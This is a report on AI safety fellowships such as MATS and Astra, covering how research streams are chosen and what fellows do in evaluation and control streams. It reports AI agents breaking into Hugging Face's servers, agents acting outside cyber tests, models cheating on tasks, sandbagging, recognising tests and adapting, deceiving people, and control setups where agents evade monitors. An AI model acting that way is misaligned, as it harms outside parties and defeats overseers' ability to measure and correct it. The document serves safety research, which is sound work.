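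Fellowships do not necessarily produce the people Shah most needed. Over the previous year or two, his team had come to need software engineers who would put obvious safety improvements into a working product more than researchers looking for the ideal solution. MATS heard something similar in 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Companies often fill such jobs with their own engineers, who already know the systems, but may consider outsiders with particular expertise, such as in evaluating language models.

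MATS has said that it pays attention to employers. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues wrote that MATS follows the field to make sure its program keeps meeting the needs of safety teams. They based their findings on 31 interviews in early 2024, around the time MATS was deciding to change its research mix.

However, MATS sorted the needs reported in the interviews more by type of person than by subject. Its types are iterators, who run experiments on an existing agenda, connectors, who create new agendas, and amplifiers, who help teams grow. According to the MATS summary, company safety teams most wanted iterators, while safety organizations with 10 to 30 staff most wanted amplifiers. An iterator can work on interpretability or control, so demand for iterators doesn't explain why one should lose places to the other.

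Later surveys have the same limitation. The organizations surveyed in BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* mainly wanted people who could lead work independently and who cared deeply about AI risk. Those preferences could be a reason to change how a fellowship selects and trains people, but they give little guidance on how many evaluation streams to run.

### How UK AISI's red team became mentors

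The stream that UK AISI's red team runs at MATS is the clearest example of an employer shaping a stream. The team attacks the safeguards on leading AI models to see whether they hold. MATS's *UKAISI Red-Team* lists six mentors, all on the institute's staff, and offers projects on safeguards against misuse, control measures and tests of how models behave.

Fellows choose from project directions based on the team's current priorities. They can decide how to approach a project and can propose their own, but the team may not accept them. The team also looks for people who will put its work ahead of long solo projects. The institute's needs therefore shape fellows' work quite directly, and fellows have much less room for their own agendas than in a typical MATS stream.

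Two of the six mentors are former fellows. Asa Cooper Stickland, who works on control and model organisms at the institute, was a MATS fellow under Owain Evans. He was mentoring at MATS by Winter 2023-24 and has also mentored at SPAR and Pivotal. Giorgi Giglemiani did interpretability research at LASR Labs before joining the institute and now helps run a stream on attacking safeguards.

Redwood Research has a similar loop with Astra. Aryan Bhatt was a fellow under Buck Shlegeris, later led a team at Redwood and then became an Astra mentor. Five of the 11 empirical mentors Constellation listed for Astra's January 2026 cohort came from Redwood, which introduced control as a research agenda. With so many Redwood mentors, Astra could offer plenty of control research even if few other employers wanted it.

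These careers make it hard to separate the supply of mentors from the demand for researchers. An organization hires a former fellow, who later mentors new fellows on the organization's problems, and some of those fellows become possible recruits. This cycle can keep a stream growing after the original reason for adding it has weakened.

Employers have a practical reason to take part in fellowships, which give them months to observe someone before making an offer. Hiring managers told MATS that they put the most weight on having worked with a candidate or on a strong reference from a colleague they trust. The hiring managers also reported a shortage of senior people who could supervise juniors, even though 87 people volunteered to supervise fellows in a single MATS cohort. Many of the 87 did not meet the advisors' standard. Taking on a fellow is also a much smaller commitment than making a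 permanent hire, and MATS pays the fellow and provides a research manager.

### The 2024 dispute over labs and governance

Commenting on MATS's review of its Winter 2023-24 cohort, Akash, who worked in AI policy, noted that fellows were most interested in working at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. He suspected that most of these fellows could do more good at METR, at the British or American government institutes, or in new organizations. He argued that MATS should shift substantially toward governance because companies could already attract and pay top technical researchers far more easily than governments could.

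Kidd replied that fellows' interests followed from their research. Many worked on subjects where the companies had leading teams, especially interpretability, while relatively few had worked on evaluations or demonstrations. He added that more people in AI safety now believed the most useful technical work would happen inside the companies, or at outside testers with special access to their models. Supporters of control held this view especially strongly. He also said that founding an organization was hard, and that he knew many former participants who had struggled to raise money.

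Akash thought this got the causes partly backwards. People who like a company's research may want to join it, but wanting to join may also lead them to choose that research. MATS selected both the mentors and the fellows, so he did not think it could treat their interests as given. The ERA fellowship had chosen differently, with two-thirds of its fellows working on governance or technical governance.

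Nanda, who acknowledged his bias as a Google DeepMind employee, found the fellows' preferences reasonable as long as they meant joining safety teams. Some research requires access to leading models, and he thought a company was often a better place for a new researcher to learn technical skills. He considered METR and the government institutes good choices for people in evaluations, but they did little other work, while interpretability researchers had strong options at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He was skeptical of inexperienced researchers starting organizations.

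Kidd's main defense on governance was that MATS had tried to find mentors and mostly failed. It approached seven governance researchers for Summer 2023, but only one was interested, and it had little success the following winter. It then contacted 25 researchers, seven of whom expressed interest, and had four governance mentors for Summer 2024. He said money did not limit the program's plans for that summer. Other fellowships were already using many of the available mentors, and he thought some policy researchers might not want to be associated with MATS's roots in the Berkeley AI alignment community.

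Both sides were partly right. The failed approaches in 2023 are good evidence that supply limited governance at the time. But by Winter 2024-25, 15 people applied to mentor in governance and strategy, and MATS accepted six of them and gave them eight of its 77 fellows. The shortage had eased enough that governance's small share was partly MATS's choice.

Another exchange was about whether mentors could judge their fellows' motives. Kidd was reassured by mentors' ratings of how committed fellows were to reducing AI risk, which had a median of 8 out of 10. A commenter objected that many of the mentors worked for the companies in question or closely with them. MATS replied that 63% of fellows who scored 5 or less had a mentor at a leading AI company, compared with 27% of those who scored 6 or more. Company mentors may have been stricter, or their streams may have attracted less committed people.

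The dispute also helps explain the later shift toward evaluations. As Nanda noted, METR and the government institutes mainly employed people to work on evaluations, but only a small part of the cohort worked on them. By giving evaluations more places, MATS moved closer to the employers Akash favored, even though he had been arguing for governance.

### What funders contributed

Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, has influenced how MATS selects mentors as well as funding the program. Kidd told Haimes that from the beginning he tried to understand how the grantmaker made funding decisions and to reproduce that process at MATS. He built the mentor selection committee from the kinds of experts the grantmaker would consult. Coefficient Giving liked the system and increased its funding for MATS.

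Haimes worried that MATS was choosing mentors based on what would bring in money. Kidd rejected that description. He said that in the early years the grantmaker's staff had discussed with MATS what kinds of research they wanted to support. But for at least two and a half years, he said, the grantmaker had trusted MATS's process, and MATS had not consulted it on mentors. He compared MATS to a regranter, which receives money from a larger funder and decides where it goes.

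This account makes it unlikely that Coefficient Giving told the program to add more evaluations or control research in the later cohorts. But it comes from the recipient of the money, and a funder doesn't have to give instructions if the program has already adopted the funder's way of judging research. Kidd said that some other funders were more selective about subjects, mentioning Longview Philanthropy and, less certainly, the Navigation Fund. These funders try to fill gaps that Coefficient Giving has left, so they may have shifted the mix of research toward other subjects.

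Funders also affect the size of a cohort. In Winter 2023-24, MATS could not afford to take as many fellows as its mentors wanted, and it acknowledged that its funding depended partly on funders' enthusiasm for its mentors. A mentor whom funders admired could therefore help MATS fund places with other mentors too.

The connection is more visible at Astra, where Coefficient Giving employed 13 of the 34 strategy and governance mentors whom Constellation listed for the January 2026 cohort. It employed none of the 11 empirical mentors, so its staff had far more direct influence over the governance stream than over evaluations or control.

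### Mentors employed by the labs

Some mentors depend on AI companies for both their salary and their place in a program. Constellation marked three of Astra's 11 empirical mentors as taking part through fellowships that their employers run with Constellation: Joe Benton of Anthropic, and Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang of OpenAI.

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and a third safety researcher, Mikita Balesni. The company said that an investigation had found they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

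The researchers disputed this. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired over how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. In a joint letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety. OpenAI has not given enough detail for an outsider to decide between the accounts.

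The January 2026 Astra cohort was due to finish its extension by the end of June, so the dismissals should not have interrupted its fellows' work. But they show that such a stream depends on the mentor's employer, which can remove the mentor in the middle of a project for reasons that have nothing to do with the fellow. Fellows may also hesitate to pursue findings that embarrass that employer, though this is an inference from the arrangement, and neither account of the dismissals describes it happening to a fellow.

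Companies can also reorganize the work. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). OpenAI may still need people to test for dangerous capabilities, but a program with a stream built around that team would have had to rebuild that stream.

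### Employer demand, mentor supply or changed views of risk?

The best explanation for the shift at MATS in 2024 is that its organizers changed their minds about which research was worth doing. They said interpretability had too large a share of the program, and then accepted a smaller proportion of the mentors who applied to work on it. They had plenty of mentors to choose from and did not cite job vacancies as the reason. Kidd also described control that year as a vital and growing part of his strategy. Redwood Research had only recently published the control agenda, so it was a new option for the organizers.

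This doesn't show that MATS had come to think AI was more dangerous, because an organizer could become less confident that interpretability would help in time without changing their view of the danger. Kidd told Haimes that people had realized how near very advanced AI might be, but he was explaining why funding had grown, not why control had gained places.

The supply of mentors matters more in particular cases. A shortage held back governance at MATS in 2023, and supply probably explains much of Astra's emphasis on control. It may also have helped evaluations and control after 2024, as former fellows became senior enough to mentor. To test this, MATS would need to publish mentor applications and acceptances by subject for every cohort, as it did for Winter 2024-25. If evaluations and control gained places mainly because more people offered to mentor in them, their share of mentor applicants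 should have risen along with their share of streams. If MATS's selection of mentors was still responsible, interpretability applicants should have kept facing lower acceptance rates.

Employer demand is the hardest of the three to measure because it operates through the other two. When a UK AISI researcher offers to mentor, the institute is both adding to the supply of mentors and looking for people with skills it can use. When advisors from Redwood or Anthropic rate a control researcher highly, they may be expressing a view about risk, a hiring need or both. Demand clearly shapes projects in the red-team stream and in the Anthropic Fellows Program, where every mentor works for the company. It is much less certain that demand determined the number of such streams.

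Dated job advertisements, sorted by subject, would help show how much employers drove the change. If employer demand came first, vacancies in evaluations and control should have increased before the number of streams did, and streams should shrink when employers stop hiring. OpenAI's reorganization offers a small test. If programs keep offering as many evaluation streams while companies cut their evaluation teams, the streams probably continue because of mentors' and organizers' own views.

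## What do fellows do in a dangerous-capability evaluation stream?

Fellows in these streams build and run tests of what a model can do, then interpret the results. Interpretation is a large part of the job because a model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to its abilities or pass by cheating.

Projects vary between MATS streams. Megan Kinniment, a METR researcher, runs one on the science of evaluation. David Peinador Veiga's Autumn 2026 stream covered dangerous capabilities in biology, chemistry and materials science. He works at Lila Sciences, which develops AI for scientific reasoning alongside automated laboratories.

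In the stream that MATS's *Megan Kinniment* describes, fellows meet their mentor twice a week and choose a project from a list or suggest their own. In the stream that MATS's *David Peinador Veiga* describes, a fellow normally takes one of three directions: building evaluations, building safeguards, or finding ways to make evaluations more trustworthy. Fellows in this stream probably can't use Lila's own systems, so they build on open-source tools with advice from subject experts.

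### From a threat to a set of tasks

An evaluation starts from a threat model, an account of who could cause harm and what steps they would have to complete. Without one, a fellow can't easily tell whether a high score matters. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* notes that AI can offer sophisticated laboratory guidance on pathogens but can't replace the biological materials and physical experiments an attacker would also need. A fellow who tests a model's knowledge of virology has measured only one step, and still has to argue that a lack of that knowledge was holding attackers back.

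Some fellows spend their whole project on the threat model. MATS's *SecureBio AI*, the page for a biosecurity group's stream, suggests studying how trends in the computing power used to run models affect how quickly dangerous biological capabilities spread. A drawback for newcomers who want a public paper is that sensitive projects may end in memos and briefings for decision-makers instead, as MATS's page *Luca Righetti, Seth Donoughe* warns.

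Fellows next choose tasks that represent the threat. Many evaluations use multiple-choice questions because they are easy to grade, but Peinador Veiga considers them a poor measure of complex, messy work. Tests that have the model write at length or use tools are closer to real use, though Peinador Veiga expects even these to become too artificial soon.

Scientific discovery is also hard to evaluate because nobody has an answer key for a new idea. One of Peinador Veiga's suggested projects would look for ways to detect when a model is doing more than recalling or recombining its training data, and to judge how plausible its output is. Another would address the gap between threat models and the tests people build, which also depend on the data and tools available. The fellow would spell out the assumptions that connect a test result to a claim about real-world risk.

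METR's tasks are more conventional. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) used 170 of them, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, took a person a few seconds. One nine-minute task was to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task was to make a program for testing financial trades run much faster. Few of these tasks are dangerous in themselves, but they measure the general competence a model would need to do complicated harmful things without help.

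METR measured how hard the tasks were by timing skilled professionals on them, in more than 800 attempts that took 2,529 hours in total. A fellow working 40 hours a week in the ten-week Autumn 2026 cohort had 400 hours. Fellows are therefore usually better off reusing an existing set of tasks, or adding a few to it, than building a comparable set from scratch.

### Building the environment and running the model

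Each task needs a scoring method and an environment, typically an isolated computer with the relevant files and tools. METR scores its tasks automatically. Some have a natural pass or fail, while others produce a continuous score, such as how much faster a program runs. For the continuous scores, Kwa and colleagues set a pass mark based on human performance.

Realism can conflict with safety at this stage. UK AISI gave AI agents internet access in a cyber evaluation because a real attacker would have it, and in a few runs the agents acted against real targets outside their task. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that the institute resumed most evaluation work around the start of October, after restricting internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reassessing its test designs.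 A fellow building a cyber evaluation now has to plan for the possibility that the agent will act outside the test.

The model also needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and feeds the results of each action back to it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR staff choose and adjust the scaffold on a small development set of tasks, fixing failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability. They then run the model on a separate, larger test set, because a scaffold tuned to the test tasks would make the model seem more capable than it is.

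Kinniment offers a project on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. The fellow would try to improve METR's general agent through further training or better scaffolding, to rule out that someone could make it much more capable with a little effort. A reader raised essentially this objection to METR's first report in 2023.

METR runs each task six times, or about 1,000 runs per model. The runs should take about a day. But the infrastructure breaks and some tasks need repairs, so the process typically takes at least one to two weeks, which is a sizable part of a ten-week fellowship.

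Fellows can use Inspect, an open-source framework from UK AISI, for much of the routine work of presenting tasks to a model, giving it tools and scoring the results. Peinador Veiga prefers applicants who have used this kind of framework, and UK AISI's red team looks for coding experience in Inspect or PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library.

### Reading the transcripts

Kinniment asks for fellows who are willing to read transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did during a run. The time-horizon paper shows why this is useful. Kwa and colleagues sorted 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model, by how they failed. GPT-4 repeated an action that wasn't working in 12 of its failures, while o1 did so in 2. Failures from giving up too early rose from 8 to 16. The comparison is imperfect because o1 failed on harder tasks, but a success rate alone would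 not have shown the change.

Successful runs need checking too, because models sometimes get the points without doing the task. METR searches for these cases with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people then review the suspicious runs.

Their decisions can affect the result more than anything else in the analysis. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded the cheating runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. The lowest figure could understate what the model can do, because it might have been able to do the tasks honestly even where it cheated.

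Models seem to be quite bad at judging the quality of their own solutions, and a fellow could take a project from Kinniment's list that investigates whether this is what limits them. If it is, researchers might be able to skip the full set of tasks and just ask a model to predict the score another agent's transcript received.

### A worked example: METR's time horizon

METR summarizes a model's results as a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which the model succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

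p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds, t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b controls how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, the curve depends on ratios of times, so going from 15 minutes to 30 changes the term inside the brackets by the same amount as going from two hours to four.

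Suppose a fellow fits the curve to a model's passes and failures and gets h = 60 minutes and b = 0.6. A 15-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the bracket equals 2. Multiplying by 0.6 gives 1.2, and 1 / (1 + exp(−1.2)) is about 0.77, so the model should succeed on about 77% of such tasks. A 240-minute task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the bracket equals −2 and the predicted success rate is about 23%.

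The result depends heavily on the required success rate. On the same curve, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about 12 minutes long, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

Other curves are possible, and one of Kinniment's projects is to find a better model of long, multistep tasks. She mentions a proposal by the philosopher Toby Ord, in which an agent has a constant risk of failing during each minute of human work in the task. If the horizon is one hour, the agent's chance of success halves with each additional hour. This curve matches the earlier one at the horizon but differs greatly from it on long tasks.

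| Human time for the task | Success on METR's curve (h = 60 minutes, b = 0.6) | Success with a constant risk of failure (h = 60 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23% | 6% |
| 16 hours | 8% | Less than 0.01% |

The bottom row may be the most important for a dangerous task. An attacker who needs only one success could exploit an 8% chance by trying repeatedly, but repeated attempts would not help with the other figure. Kinniment finds the constant-risk idea interesting but notes that it does not fit METR's data in some ways. One apparent mismatch is that the idea implies an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, whereas METR found a larger gap.

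The 8% could mean that the model has a small chance of completing each 16-hour task, or that it reliably completes a few and never completes the rest. METR found a mixture when it tested a GPT-5 agent on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again helps an attacker only with tasks in the last group.

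### Where the calculation can go wrong

The human times are easy to get wrong. In a small experiment on METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the code's maintainers. If the fellow in the example had timed maintainers instead of contractors, and the same ratio held for every task, the 60-minute horizon would have been between 3 and 12 minutes, even though the model was just as capable. METR recommends thinking of its times as those of a new hire or freelancer with little knowledge of the project.

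Many of the task times are also uncertain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR used an expert's estimate for 29% of its 228 tasks because it had too few valid human successes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%.

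The curve fits badly in places. When Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine how difficulty for AI varies with human time, they found that it hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A fellow who reported only the multiplier would make the two seem equally difficult.

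Repeated runs also make it easy to overstate the amount of evidence. Six runs on each of 228 tasks produce 1,368 results, but these are far from independent, since a model that fails a task once will often fail it again and may fail similar tasks too. To account for this, METR resamples families of similar tasks, then tasks within each family, then individual runs. In the original paper, it repeated this 10,000 times and used the spread of the results as its margin of error.

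Most of these problems affect the level of the time horizon more than its growth. If a set of tasks happens to be easy for AI, every model's horizon will be too long, but the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's may be about right. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR biased the result by using more skilled people on the harder tasks.

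A 60-minute time horizon is a measure of task difficulty. It doesn't mean that the model can work unsupervised for an hour, or that it takes an hour to do the task. The models METR tests are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

### What does a failure rule out?

A model that succeeds at a task one time in three would still fail six runs in a row about 9% of the time, so six failures don't rule out a capability that would worry anyone planning a defense. More runs help, but a task at which the model very rarely succeeds can require hundreds.

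*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, a paper by MATS fellows, examined two methods for estimating how often a model succeeds at tasks it rarely completes. The milestone method divides a task into stages, estimates the success rate for each, and multiplies the rates together. If a model has a 20% chance of success at each of three stages, it should complete the whole task about once in 125 attempts. A hundred full attempts would have a 45% chance of showing no successes, whereas a few dozen attempts at each stage would be enough for a rough estimate. In expert best-of-N, a human expert guides the model by choosing among several of its suggested actions, and researchers then lower the estimated success rate to account for the help.

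The fellows compared the estimates with the models' true success rates and found that both methods tended to underestimate them. The milestone method did so on many real-world tasks because its assumptions were too restrictive. In the example, a model might find a route that skipped the second stage, and it would then be wrong to multiply by that stage's 20%. Expert best-of-N was even further off, and on every task, because of a flaw in how it adjusts for the expert's help. The paper recommends borrowing from the large literature on Monte Carlo estimation, which uses random sampling to estimate quantities that are hard to calculate directly.

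This is a good example of a useful fellowship project. It did not need a new dangerous task or access to a company's secret model, and it found underestimates, the errors that matter most for safety because they could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

Statistics can't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. Peinador Veiga lists several ways this happens. A model may refuse to answer, format its answer incorrectly or run into a broken tool, and an automatic scorer will record each of these as inability. It may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Other faults inflate the score, such as training data that contained the answers. Fellows could develop checks for one or more of these problems and apply them to existing public tests. The SecureBio stream looks for people who can demonstrate sandbagging and elicitation gaps (failures to draw out a model's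 full ability) in misuse tests.

A failure therefore shows only that the model did not do these tasks with the tools, budget and number of attempts it was given. Readers can judge that claim only if developers publish these details. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations. Two of its co-authors, Righetti and Donoughe, offer MATS projects on standards, checklists and reviews of companies' published results.

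### When the model knows it is a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is in a test, has become a serious problem for this work. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may give the answers that evaluators expect. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on UK AISI's pre-release testing, reports more broadly that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

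A model that notices it is being tested may still behave as it normally would, but researchers can no longer assume it believed its actions would have real consequences.

Test recognition is a worse problem for propensity evaluations than for capability evaluations. If a model recognizes a capability test and still tries its best, the result is valid, so the main worry is sandbagging. A propensity test is supposed to reveal what the model would do when it thinks the situation is real, so recognition undermines the test.

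One response is to make tests more convincing. AIAIAI.FYI notes that inconsistent data or unrealistic responses from tools can give a test away. Fellows therefore do a lot of work on details such as file histories and plausible emails. UK AISI's red-team stream offers projects on improving Petri and Bloom, automated tools for auditing a model's behavior, partly by making their scenarios more realistic. Another response is to rely less on tests. OpenAI, for example, also monitors its models during training and internal use.

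Researchers can find signs of awareness in a model's written reasoning only if the model writes down what influenced it. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, another paper by MATS fellows, tested whether models do this. It combined two measures into a single score: faithfulness, which is whether the reasoning acknowledges a hint that changed the model's answer, and verbosity, which is whether it mentions every factor needed to solve the problem. The fellows tested several model families on three standard question sets. Some models seemed faithful but were still hard to monitor because they left out important factors, and the families differed sharply. The fellows released their code in Inspect so that others could repeat the work. The questions were ordinary academic ones, so the scores may not carry over to an agent that has something to hide.

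### Do capability tests age too quickly?

A common criticism is that capability tests soon go out of date, as the time horizon illustrates. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because only five tasks were that long. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR researcher predicted that colleagues might struggle to create similar tasks hard enough to keep up with AI progress.

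Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published another update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding new measurements but acknowledging that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length grows by about 55% during a ten-week program such as MATS's Autumn 2026 cohort, and almost fivefold over the program and a six-month extension combined. A test that is difficult for models when a fellow designs it may therefore be easy for them by the time the paper comes out.

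Longer tasks are only a partial solution, because timing people on them costs more and open-ended work is difficult to score automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR has added tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. Such tasks may stay useful as tests for longer, but they depend on expert graders, who are expensive and may disagree.

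Evaluators can also measure how much a model speeds up a person's work. Kinniment suggests a project on converting time horizons into an expected speed-up. A pilot in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured speed-up directly. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered only one task, but researchers can repeat the comparison with newer models without having to find a task that AI can't do.

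Fellows' work on methods is also likely to stay useful longer than any particular test. A better way to estimate rare successes or detect sandbagging can still help after models have mastered the tasks used to develop it.

### Capability and intent

The second criticism is that capability tests reveal little about whether a model would do harm. They are designed to measure what a model can do. This limitation matters more as models become more capable, because once a model has been shown to be able to carry out an attack, further proof adds little and evaluators need to know whether it would.

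Evaluation streams have responded by adding propensity tests. MATS lists Kinniment's stream under dangerous-capability evaluations, but the stream's stated emphasis is on alignment and on how easily people can monitor models. One of its projects is to build tests in which an agent can sabotage a product and evade or disrupt the software monitoring the agent. METR was also exploring propensity evaluations in early 2026 (METR, 2026).

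OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes one such test, which OpenAI built after its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. The test measures how often a model goes beyond its authorized target when it faces a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. GPT-6 Astra is the more capable model, so a capability test alone would have suggested that the danger had grown. But OpenAI designed the evaluation around a known incident, and a model that behaves well in a familiar kind of situation could still overstep in a new one.

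METR did not put much weight on propensity benchmarks or artificial demonstrations of misalignment in its first Frontier Risk Report, a study of the most advanced models inside four AI companies. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), it drew on real incidents, cases of models cheating in METR's own tests, the incentives that training creates, and the companies' experiments. METR concluded that agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to complete hard tasks or appear to complete them. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

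Propensity tests are therefore a reasonable answer to the criticism, but so far they provide weaker evidence than the capability tests they accompany. Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a model may behave well in a test only because it recognized that it was being tested.

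## What do fellows do in an AI control stream?

Fellows in these streams build settings in which an AI agent could do harm, add safeguards, and measure how well the safeguards hold when the agent tries to defeat them. Most of this work is engineering. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research expects his fellows to spend about 20% of their time on conceptual work and 80% on implementing and running experiments, according to MATS's *Marius Hobbhahn*.

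### Measuring what a safeguard is worth

An experiment needs a useful task for the agent and a way for it to do harm while doing that task. For instance, the agent might have to fix a fault in a company's software while secretly trying to leak a password. Anthropic and Meta have published results from tests that pair a main task with a hidden one, according to *ControlConf 2026* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI's account of a conference it held with Redwood Research. Fellows may have to create many such cases before they can run any tests. Hobbhahn warns applicants that generating the data takes a lot of work at the start.

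The fellow then measures both safety and usefulness. Suppose an agent told to attack succeeds in 60 of 100 attempts without safeguards, but in 15 of 100 when a monitor can block suspicious actions. When the same agent works honestly, it completes 80 of 100 jobs without the monitor and 72 with it, because of false alarms. The monitor would then prevent three-quarters of the successful attacks and reduce the agent's useful work by a tenth.

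Both figures matter because a company could prevent every attack by never running the agent. The opening talk at ControlConf raised the possibility that safety depends less on inventing new techniques than on whether companies will give up some capability to use them. If so, a fellow who reduced the share of work lost to the monitor from a tenth to a fiftieth might do more good than one who made the monitor slightly harder to beat.

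The 15% figure also depends on what happens after an alarm. If the company catches every failed attack and shuts the agent down after the first, the agent has a 15% chance of ever succeeding. If the company restarts it each time, the agent has about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Human procedures therefore matter, and Redwood Research's *An overview of areas of control work* includes them as a research subject, along with test settings, software and experiments on how people currently use AI.

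The hardest part is often working out what a capable, hostile model would attempt. If the fellow playing the attacker overlooks a good strategy, the safeguard will seem stronger than it is. One project idea from Google DeepMind's stream is to study how far a scheming model could undermine control by constantly acting borderline suspicious.

After trying to sketch a full argument that a system was safe, Josh Clymer concluded in Redwood Research's *Takeaways from sketching a control safety case* that every step involves assumptions, including the choice of test tasks. Clymer had previously thought that a control evaluation could use a team of attackers, a set of safeguards and some computing power to produce a reliable limit on the risk. Because of these assumptions, the reasons for thinking that a fellow's measurements apply to a real deployment need as much scrutiny as the measurements themselves.

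### How much freedom do fellows have?

Mentors choose or propose most of the projects in streams run by Redwood Research, Apollo Research, Google DeepMind and UK AISI. Fellows have more freedom in how they do the work.

| Stream | Choice of project | Working arrangements | What mentors look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | Mentors assign projects by default but hear pitches | Weekly meeting of 30–60 minutes, perhaps daily stand-ups | Fast experiments, quantitative reasoning, clear thinking about AI safety |
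| Apollo Research, monitoring | One project for everyone, divided into subprojects | Two group calls a week, no side projects | Interest in this project, enjoyment of tinkering with language models |
| Google DeepMind | Fellows rank projects from a list | Teams of two or three with weekly guidance | Strong engineering, sound experimental design, knowledge of the field |
| UK AISI, control | The mentor proposes several projects but hears pitches | Weekly hour on the fellow's research log | Interest in AI safety, programming experience |

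Redwood wants "fast empirical iterators and strategists," according to MATS's *Redwood Research*. Its research topics include high-stakes control, which aims to prevent a single disastrous act such as an escape, and diffuse control, which deals with harm spread over many tasks. It also offers work on model organisms and on how AI might develop, so a fellow's research could differ considerably depending on the mentor. Fellows can expect to work with Redwood's staff.

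Apollo's monitoring stream offers the least choice of subject. Its monitors use only what an agent writes and does, not the agent's internal workings. Hobbhahn prefers fellows to work on the project full-time, and reports that people have called the stream "intense, but in a good way." Fellows still make many of the day-to-day decisions, and he hopes that after a few weeks they will understand the project better than he does. They aim to submit a paper to a leading machine-learning conference before the extension ends.

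Google DeepMind's mentors publish a list of projects near the start of the program. Fellows can read the literature and question the mentors before ranking their choices, and they can name preferred teammates. The examples in MATS's *Google DeepMind* include building a setting to study sabotaged decisions and testing whether models can detect that they are being monitored.

The company's mentors differ in how much choice they give fellows over projects. David Lindner tells applicants not to expect to work on their own research idea, according to MATS's *David Lindner*. Mary Phuong proposes about five projects, has fellows look for flaws in them, and lets them choose one to run themselves. In MATS's *Mary Phuong*, she describes herself as "pretty hands-off" and is open to fellows' own proposals, but warns that she would be a less useful advisor on those.

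UK AISI's control stream has the shortest list of essential requirements: an existing interest in AI safety and experience with Python or a similar programming language. Its mentor, Alan Cooney, leads the institute's work on autonomous systems and control. He also welcomes research experience and familiarity with ControlArena, a software library for control experiments. According to MATS's *Alan Cooney*, he rules out people who are mainly interested in conceptual research. They would probably be better suited to Redwood.

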